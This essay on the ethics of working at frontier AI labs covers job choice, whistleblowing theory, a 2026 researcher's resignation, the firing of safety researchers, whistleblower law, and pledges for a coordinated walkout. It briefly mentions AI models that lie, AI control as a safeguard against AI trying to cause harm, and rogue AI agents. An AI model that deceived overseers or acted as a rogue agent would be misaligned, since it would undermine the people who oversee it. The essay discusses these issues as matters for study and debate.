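Reasonable people would still disagree about Ruth. Some may want an American lab to move faster because they fear a dictatorship's superintelligence more than an accident, or because they think the danger is tiny and faster progress will cure diseases sooner. Others might advise her to learn the trade for two years and then move to safety. Someone who replied to Ellen's post goes further and recommends capabilities jobs to worried people, arguing that they see more of what the lab is building and that managers can't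 dismiss an alarmed engineer as easily as someone whose whole job is safety. Ruth can easily test the two-year plan by applying to safety teams now, since an offer would mean she doesn't need the two years.

### An alignment researcher

Anders is finishing a doctorate on detecting deception in AI models. He has offers from a frontier lab's alignment team and from a nonprofit that tests models for several labs. The lab role passes the first step more easily than Ruth's, because without it the lab would know less about whether its models lie. He should still ask how much of the alignment team's work goes into products.

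The comparison between the two jobs is much harder. The lab has better models and more computing power, so Anders expects to produce twice as many useful results there, and it is more likely to use what its own staff discover. But the nonprofit can influence several labs, and outsiders have done so before. AI control, a set of methods for using AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm, began at the nonprofit Redwood Research before labs took it up. Anders writes down his guesses:

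| | Lab | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Useful results in three years | 2 | 1 |
| Labs that might use each result | 1 | 3 |
| Chance that each of those labs uses it | 50% | 20% |
| Expected uses | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Share that the runner-up would have achieved | 80% | 50% |
| Difference Anders makes | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Once Anders considers who would otherwise do each job, the nonprofit job looks better than the lab job. Many excellent people apply to lab safety teams, whereas the nonprofit pays less and has trouble hiring. But if the lab's runner-up would achieve only 60% as much as Anders, his contribution there rises to 0.4 and the lab job is the better choice. He can't know that figure, but he can ask the hiring manager how long the post has been open and what will happen if he declines.

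With the two jobs this close, the lab's terms could decide between them. Anders asks for permission to publish research that makes the lab look bad and to write about AI policy in his own name. If the lab refuses both, his results are less likely to reach anyone else, and he should probably choose the nonprofit. If it agrees, he can accept the job and list a few conditions under which he would leave, such as if managers move him to product work for more than three months or release a model after hiding his team's findings. He should also live on something close to the nonprofit's salary, so he can still afford to move there.

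Rogero would object that the lab will use Anders's research to build more reliable products and then scale faster. 80,000 Hours would probably encourage him to consider both offers. They disagree partly about facts. If OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because its staff could measure deception, then work like his can stop a dangerous release, and the 50% estimate that a lab uses it may be too low. If OpenAI cancelled it mainly to protect its business, Anders should expect the lab to listen to him when honesty also helps sales, and he should lower the estimate. Someone who thinks it is wrong to take any part in building superintelligence now would turn the lab down whatever the figures in the table.

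## When should an insider speak out or resign, and what have past resignations achieved?

Exit conditions help a researcher decide when to reconsider a job, but they don't cover how to leave it. Someone who decides that a frontier lab is acting wrongly can leave quietly, leave and say why, or stay and object. The usual terms for these responses, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organization or no longer buying from it, and voice means trying to change it by complaining to its managers or the public.

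Hirschman asked why Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though trucks were taking their business. The state covered the railways' losses, so competition put little pressure on managers to improve, and the customers who switched to trucks were the ones who would have complained most. Similarly, if the people most worried about safety are the first to resign from a lab, its managers can end up hearing fewer objections. By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left within a few months, according to Fortune (2024).

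The possibility of exit can also strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone they believe might leave. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War but didn't resign in protest. Johnson tolerated their dissent, and would greet one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing," but he continued the bombing. Each official could tell himself that the policy would be even worse without him, and this became more convincing as the war got worse.

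Unlike a diner who switches restaurants, a researcher who leaves a lab still lives in the world that the lab may endanger, so it makes sense to leave and then keep objecting from outside. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project under orders not to explain why, so his colleagues learned nothing from his departure.

### When whistleblowing is permitted or required

Whistleblowing is a kind of voice in which an insider reveals a serious danger or wrong without the organization's approval. The philosopher Richard De George developed an influential account of it in the early 1980s, when he wrote about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire if another car hit it from behind. He set out five conditions:

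1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to their immediate superior.
3. If that achieved nothing, the employee has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board.
4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer.
5. The employee has good reason to believe that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

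De George thinks whistleblowing is permissible if the first three conditions hold and required if all five do. A safety evaluator who can prove that managers deleted a failed test from a published report, and who has complained to the board without result, could easily meet all five.

Michael Davis, another philosopher, argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that this account misdescribes most whistleblowers. It treats them like passers-by who can prevent an accident but don't have to ruin themselves to do it. Yet whistleblowers often lose their careers, seldom have good reason to expect success, and sometimes speak when it is too late to prevent anything. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer, had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. After it exploded in 1986, he told investigators what had happened. His testimony couldn't save the seven people on board, but most people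 think he was right to give it.

Davis bases the duty to speak out on a person's own part in the wrong. He thinks people must reveal what they learned through work for an organization they joined voluntarily if they believe that the organization is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak. These beliefs must be true and well supported. He doesn't require proof that would convince an outsider, or any hope of success.

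Suppose a cleaner finds a hidden test report in a lab's wastebasket. The cleaner can warn the public just as well as the engineer who built the model, and De George's conditions apply equally to both. Davis's account puts the duty on the engineer, which fits the common feeling that people owe more when they helped create the danger. But it gives the cleaner almost no guidance, and nobody can be certain of having the duty because the account requires the whistleblower's belief to be true. It may also seem to excuse an engineer who resigns in silence, even though the lab can keep using a training method that the engineer invented. Davis seems closer to the truth about who owes the public an explanation, and De George's conditions are good advice on how to give one.

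### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced on X that he had resigned, writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not understood how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

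He also wrote that people at the labs "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone before the decade is over, and that many executives and senior researchers who choose their words to sound sensible in the press express fear in private. According to AFP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he thinks no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He suggested the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable, and urged other researchers not to keep their heads down just because "it's happening anyway".

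Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, as he explained in Axios' *Scoop*. He still owns equity in OpenAI. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners, and he thought his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive. But he didn't accuse Anthropic of any specific misconduct, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors.

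Giving up the shares made his warning more believable, since someone who mainly wanted to promote Anthropic could have waited two months and kept them. His OpenAI equity is a smaller problem than it looks, because accusing OpenAI of recklessness is unlikely to raise the equity's value.

Less than an hour and a half after the first post, Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about what people at the labs believe. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces the reply, in which Hubinger prefaces the figure of more than 10% within a decade with "I personally think". The estimate is his own, though a fact box beside AFP's story in The Korea Times attributed it to Anthropic. Hubinger considered the risk from current models low.

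Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know how likely literal extinction was, but found the current pace "frankly terrifying". On September 13 Dario Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

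They agreed about the danger but much less about what to do. In an essay published the day before, Amodei wrote that pacing AI development did not mean halting training. Marks explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which is close to Coxon's description. All of them kept their jobs, so they either thought staying was better or had not yet concluded that they should leave.

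### What the critics objected to

Some critics rejected the prediction itself. *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) called it "absolutely preposterous". *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) argued that apocalyptic claims are a familiar way to build market hype and influence regulation, and that they terrorize the public while AI is already harming people through pollution, fake nude images and disinformation. Those harms are real, but the marketing theory is less convincing when the claim comes from an employee who has just given up his shares than when it comes from an executive who is about to sell some.

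Other critics doubted that he knew enough. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that anyone could be so sure "after six weeks on the job". Coxon said it was four months, and he had spent most of the three years at OpenAI. Still, four months is a short time to judge Anthropic. Skeptics also noticed that The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive story quoting him 18 minutes before the thread appeared. The timing shows that he planned the announcement, but that is no reason to think it was false.

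Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon named no project to shut down, no leader who should resign and no law to pass, and published no emails or documents. Forlini quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who said Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he had revealed nothing new about either company's practices. But Forlini thought such a vague post might make it easier for other researchers to speak out, since they would feel less pressure to prove everything.

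Krietzberg is mostly right by De George's conditions, under which Coxon had no duty to go public because he offered no documents. What he should have done inside the company first is less clear. De George's internal steps suit a defect that managers don't know about or could fix, and warning your superiors about a danger achieves little if they are more worried about it than you are. Davis's account supports Coxon better, because pretraining makes the next model more capable and Coxon learned at work what his colleagues said in private. But on that account he had a duty to speak only if racing is a serious wrong, and many who agreed with him about the danger would deny that it is.

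### Reach and effect

Several people had already left frontier labs with similar warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares how far the warnings spread.

| Departure | Announcement | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | Newspaper interview | No comparable figure |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Posts on X | 6.1 million views |
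| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Letter on X | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Posts on X | Over 100 million views within days |

By September 13 Coxon's first post had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but this probably overstates Coxon's audience because X can count the same person's views more than once. Seniority doesn't explain the difference, since Leike had led a large safety effort at OpenAI and Hinton, who put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, is a Nobel laureate.

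The number of people a warning reaches doesn't determine how much it changes. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him equity worth most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on these agreements in May, OpenAI released former employees from them within days. Other departures that month added to the pressure, so the change wasn't due to him alone. But he had objected to a specific clause that the company could change at once, and his refusal is much easier to connect to the result than Leike's posts are to anything OpenAI did later.

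What people do after leaving also matters. Leike went to Anthropic, so his exit moved a leading safety researcher from one competitor to another. Sharma planned to become "invisible" and study poetry, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Kokotajlo founded a research nonprofit and was still warning about the race two years later. He told senators that he had resigned partly so that he could speak more freely (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Hinton also kept speaking. More than three years after Hinton left Google, Senator Bernie Sanders invited him to address a private Senate briefing on September 16, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*).

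### What followed, and what one thread caused

Dozens of members of Congress called for action within days (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session, and Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The following week, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). At a hearing on September 30, Hawley proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

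The people who control the legislative calendar were less eager. The House had only four working days left before a six-week election recess. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. President Trump largely dismissed the warnings, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation when AI executives came to the White House on September 29.

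New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on October 5 alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) lists the bills before the council. One would give whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from their reports. Others would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances and require outside validation of some systems.

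Very little of this can have come from one thread. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, about a week apart from a similar announcement by Anthropic. Lab employees signed their joint statement the same month, and OpenAI paused training in August. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and on the day of the resignation OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model. Sanders was already working on his bill, and Hawley's hearing was about the rogue agents.

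The public was also more willing to listen. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said that building data centers rapidly was not a good thing, and some politicians who had welcomed data centers were now trying to stop them. Economists who study the deaths of star scientists can compare the affected fields with thousands of similar ones in which no star died, but nobody can observe what would have happened in September 2026 if Coxon had kept his job.

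Some effects are easier to trace. Hubinger replied directly to Coxon with a numerical estimate of the danger, and a CNN interviewer got Amodei to take a position on Coxon's claims. Hubinger and Amodei have more authority than Coxon, and journalists and legislators can quote their statements for years. The resignation also led to Coxon's invitation to New York. These changes in what people have said on the record are modest compared with 169 million views.

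They could still matter more than the work he stopped doing. By the rough estimate used earlier for a researcher who refuses a job, his absence delays the frontier by about two and a half hours. If a law would delay it by six months, or about 4,400 hours, speaking out would need to raise the chance of that law by only about 1 in 1,750 to have the same expected effect. Speaking out might also lower that chance, if enough legislators react like Solender's anonymous Democrat.

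### How alarm spreads

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in 1999 how a risk can suddenly dominate public debate. People judge a danger to be more likely when examples come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an "availability cascade", each person who expresses alarm makes the danger easier for others to imagine, so more people express alarm. One of their examples was the 1989 panic over Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples. They thought the panic went far beyond the evidence.

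They distinguished two mechanisms that reinforce each other. In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it. Suppose people announce in turn whether they think a warning is true, and each has private evidence that is right two times in three. If the first two both say yes, a third whose own evidence points to no should still say yes, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that faces the same choice, so a thousand people may agree on the strength of two people's evidence. If people follow their own evidence whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, the crowd settles on the wrong answer one time in five.

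In a reputational cascade, people say what they expect others to approve of. A senator who privately doubts the danger may call for hearings because doing nothing would look careless.

Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's audience was larger than Sharma's, but audience size is not evidence of whether either of them was right. Forlini quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who worried that fear without specifics would produce "terrible policy", which is a reasonable concern when legislators write laws in a week.

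The replies from lab employees are better evidence than the number of views the thread got. Hubinger and Marks didn't form their opinions by reading Coxon, and they may have kept quiet about them until someone else spoke. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade. But people at these labs read the same research and often know one another socially, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers. Outsiders would learn more if the labs anonymously surveyed all their staff, including those who think the danger is small.

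### What speaking can cost

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

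Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI calls their conduct a "breach of trust" and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

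Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information was involved. Both could be partly true, since a company might have a sensible rule against sharing certain data and enforce it more strictly against people who have become a nuisance. It would help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed product staff for similar breaches. For comparison, OpenAI had earlier fired two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

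Even a justified dismissal can discourage other people from speaking up if they can't tell which rule it enforced. The three fired researchers wrote that they feared communications about their firing had discouraged open disagreement about safety. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) also reports this concern. An employee who isn't sure what is allowed may decide not to call an outside evaluator. De George's advice to try internal channels first depends on those channels being reasonably safe.

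Even insiders who can object freely, without being fired, may change nothing. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how competition can leave formal ethical oversight in place but with little influence on decisions. For example, reviewers may only be able to advise, or may get the model two days before launch. The study draws on public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, so it is better evidence of how this could happen than of how often it does.

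### What the law protects

An AI whistleblower in the United States must rely mostly on laws written for other purposes. Federal law protects employees who report securities fraud from retaliation. That protection matters more as labs sell shares to the public, because hiding a dangerous test result from investors may be fraud. Federal law also lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. But much of what worries insiders breaks no law. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of serious AI dangers and security flaws if Congress passed it.

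California went further with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. Europe relies on its general whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2, 2026.

| | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Depends on the law | Securities fraud and some other violations | Regulators and, in some cases, managers |
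| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority to act |
| EU law | Staff, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public |

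SB 53 defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also requires large developers to give the employees it covers an anonymous way to report dangers internally. An older state law still protects other California employees who report illegal conduct.

EU law protects people who go public if they first told the authorities and the authorities took no adequate action within a set period, usually three months. They can go straight to the public if there is imminent danger or they have good reason to expect retaliation or a cover-up. An employer that punishes someone who reported a breach has to prove that it had another reason. That would considerably help a researcher in Paris, but probably not one in San Francisco.

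None of these laws fits Coxon's case well. As a pretraining researcher he was probably outside SB 53's special protection, and his post on X didn't count as a report to the attorney general. The three OpenAI researchers had jobs much closer to the ones SB 53 covers, but METR, a private organization, isn't on the law's list of recipients. An employee who wants legal protection should therefore speak to a lawyer before anyone else outside the company, and should usually take documents to a regulator rather than a journalist.

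### Staying, speaking or leaving

Staying makes most sense for people who object to something the lab could fix and who have some power to fix it. An evaluator who can delay a release, for example, may do more good by staying than by leaving and giving interviews. But if managers have ignored the same objection three times, the evaluator may have become like the doubters among Johnson's officials, who were allowed to object but had little influence.

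Speaking out while still employed is an underrated choice, at least where the employer tolerates it. Hubinger said publicly that his company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and he could keep working there on one. He gave an opinion and revealed no confidential data, which is one important difference from what OpenAI alleges about the researchers it fired. Public statements by current staff are also harder to dismiss as the complaints of people who left on bad terms. But a lab can let its staff speak very candidly without changing anything, and an employee who calls the work a threat to everyone and keeps doing it will have to explain why.

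Leaving makes most sense when the work itself is the problem. A pretraining researcher who thinks faster progress is dangerous can't fix that by objecting in meetings, and loses little influence over safety by leaving. A safety researcher has more reason to stay, because resigning may remove one of the few people at the company who would notice a bad test result.

A person can resign from a job only once, so the timing matters. Suppose a general warning today has a 2% chance of changing policy, while proof of a clear breach would have a 20% chance. If a researcher has a 25% chance of finding such proof in the coming year, and could still give the general warning if none turned up, waiting gives a 6.5% chance of changing policy. This assumes the researcher will speak when the time comes. But people get used to their surroundings, take on mortgages and lose access to information. If the chance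 of following through is below about 31%, it is better to speak now. A pretraining researcher who waits also spends the year making models more capable.

Someone who resigns will usually achieve more with one specific demand than with a general warning. Kokotajlo could point to a contract clause for OpenAI to delete. Coxon could have asked Anthropic to adopt a particular safeguard before training its next model, and reporters could have asked the company every month whether it had.

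## What can people achieve together that none could achieve alone?

On July 28, 2026, six weeks before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on his own, more than a thousand frontier lab employees jointly published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that AI could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of automated AI development.

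The list had more than 1,200 names a day later and more than 1,300 by September. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

### The means to slow down

The signers asked for the means to carry out a slowdown later, not for one now. Those means would presumably include a way to check what a rival's data centers are training, a rule for when everyone must slow down, and someone to enforce it. In an assurance game, such checks let each side trust the other's restraint. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause".

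This limited request attracted support from people who disagree about the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz collected some of their reasons in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether anyone will ever need to slow AI down, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. His colleague Leo Gao thinks people must slow the race to survive. Ball probably wouldn't have supported a demand for an immediate slowdown, though Gao probably would have.

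Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, thought the signers were far too gentle. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2% to 20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it might allow. Soares is right that the wording hides how frightened some signers are, but a blunter statement with only 50 names would have been easier for Washington to ignore.

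OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios. That support made signing safer, so a signature is weak evidence of what someone would give up. By one count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and lawyers. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, was notably absent.

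### What Washington has done since

The US government could already hold back a single model. It had recently made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI delay the full release of another. But it had, and still has, no way to slow every lab at once.

In September Amodei published a plan for creating one. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes its main steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, with desks, badges and company laptops. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei also ranked possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest, and testing models before release would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on AI that develops its own successors,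 the closest of these to what the signers had in mind.

Amodei also asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a joint pause could look like one. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that even an unfounded fear of lawsuits may deter labs from cooperating, and proposes new laws or official guidance to protect them. Altman replied that his company could work on safety without waiting for an exemption. He is probably right about sharing accident reports, but an agreement to limit how fast everyone develops AI is much closer to what the law forbids.

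President Trump rejected a slowdown on September 13, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", though he said guardrails were possible. Two days later, Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was divided and inactive, and that major legislation or global cooperation would probably have to wait for a serious incident.

The White House then produced its own agreement, a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "police yourselves". Amodei signed it and called it only "a start". In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according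 to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The United States and China have also begun talks. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

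An auditor who could confirm that a lab had slowed down would be useful in a slowdown, as would a channel for warning Beijing. But the accord is voluntary, the companies hire their own auditors, and nobody has agreed on a pace. The statement is also hard to credit with any of this, because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack a week earlier, and that disclosure alone would have prompted some response.

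### Pledges that bind only if enough people sign

The signers risked little because they were asking somebody else to act. Researchers could also slow the labs directly by all stopping work at the same time, but nobody wants to be the only one who walks out. An assurance contract, a pledge that binds its signers only if enough others sign, is meant to solve this problem. Crowdfunding often works this way. A thousand people each promise $50 towards a film, and the website charges them only if the total reaches the target.

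Suppose 100 researchers are considering a walkout. Each one who walks out loses 10, counting lost pay and career risk. If at least 60 walk out, AI development slows and all 100 gain 30, including those who stayed. The table shows what one researcher ends up with. In the pledge column, signers walk out only if at least 60 people sign.

| Others who walk out or sign | Walk out without a pledge | Sign the pledge | Stay at work |
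|---|---|---|---|
| 58 or fewer | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 59 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 or more | 20 | 20 | 30 |

Without a pledge, a researcher who expects only 30 others to walk out would lose 10 by joining them. If everyone expects this, nobody walks out, even though each of the 100 would gain 20 if they all did. The pledge removes the fear of acting alone, because a signer whose colleagues don't sign keeps working and loses nothing.

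The pledge doesn't remove the temptation to leave the walkout to others. If 60 colleagues have already signed, a researcher gets 30 by staying at work and 20 by signing. If exactly 60 people sign, none of them wants to withdraw, because the walkout would then collapse, but each would rather have been one of the 40 who stayed. A selfish researcher should sign only if there is more than a one in three chance that exactly 59 others sign, given that at least 59 do.

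Organizers could raise the trigger to all 100 signatures, so that nobody could benefit from the walkout without joining it. But then a single refusal would prevent the walkout. Even if each researcher is 95% likely to sign, the chance that all 100 do is only about 0.6%.

The temptation not to sign is much weaker for people who care about everyone. A 60th signature produces a net gain of 2,400, which is 30 for each of 100 people minus 10 for each of the 60 who walk out, while an unnecessary signature loses only 10. They should therefore sign if the chance that theirs is the 60th signature is above about 1 in 240. If each of the other 99 independently has a 70% chance of signing, that chance is about 1 in 140, so an impartial researcher would sign even though a selfish one would refuse. Many people at the labs say they are worried about all of humanity, and the pledge would be a fair test of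 that.

### A walkout by researchers

A proposal from May 2026 would apply this idea to seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Researchers would promise to stop capabilities work for some number of months if enough of their peers across the labs made the same promise. The proposal doesn't specify how many months or how many peers. Researchers would first answer a survey about what conditions they could accept.

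A website would show how many people had signed at each lab, with letters in place of the labs' names. Signers would know when the trigger was close and could plan for it. Safety work would be exempt, so a signer could either take unpaid leave or come to the office and work only on safety projects. The public tallies could be useful even if the walkout never happened, because they would show how many insiders were willing to make a sacrifice. If hardly anyone signed, there would be reason to doubt that the industry can restrain itself.

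The most obvious barrier is that a lab might fire people who walk out. US law protects many employees who act together over pay or working conditions, but it may not protect a strike over what a company builds. Foreigners risk more, because someone on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has 60 days to find another sponsor. About two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad, though many of them now have permanent residence or citizenship.

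Researchers in China would face closer government scrutiny than those in America and have fewer precedents for a walkout. If they kept working, a six-month walkout by American researchers would use up most of an American lead of seven to nine months. The walkout would have even less effect if an American lab stayed open. For example, if xAI was four months behind and its staff kept working, the frontier would be delayed by about four months, however long the walkout lasted.

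Keeping signers anonymous protects them from their managers, but it also means nobody would know who had broken the promise. Once 65 people have signed, any one of them can quietly stay at work without stopping the walkout. If six do, only 59 walk out and the walkout fails. Organizers could reduce this risk by publishing the names as soon as the pledge takes effect, though some people would then refuse to sign.

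### When scientists have held back together

Biologists have twice done something similar without a formal contract. The moratorium on recombinant DNA research began in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including ones that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. At the Asilomar conference the following February, about 140 people agreed to match each experiment with precautions suited to its risk. Riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded.

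The second case concerns mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Mirror bacteria might escape the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create them without strong evidence that they were safe, and that funders should not support attempts. Some of these scientists had been working towards mirror life and gave it up, although they thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away.

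| | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do the work | A modest number of laboratories | A few specialist groups, and not soon | Dozens of companies in rival countries |
| Who paid for it | Mostly public funders | Mostly public funders and foundations | Investors and customers |
| What people gave up | Some experiments, for months | One distant goal | Their employer's main business |
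| How easy the work is to recognize | Fairly easy | Fairly easy | Hard, since safe and dangerous models train on the same chips |

Money is probably the most important difference between the biologists and the AI labs. A biologist who put off an experiment in 1974 kept the same salary and could do a different experiment, and a public funder could refuse grants to anyone who did the experiment anyway. But investors in a frontier lab would punish it for holding back. The timing also differs, because biologists renounced mirror bacteria before anyone had built a company on them, while the labs already use AI to do much of their research.

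AI researchers could imitate the mirror-life warning more easily if they chose a narrower target. The agreement Amodei thinks would be easiest to reach, a ban on uses such as biological weapons, resembles that warning because few companies would lose money from it. But the danger the signers described comes from general progress in AI, and the companies make their money by selling that progress.

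### Google's employees and the Pentagon

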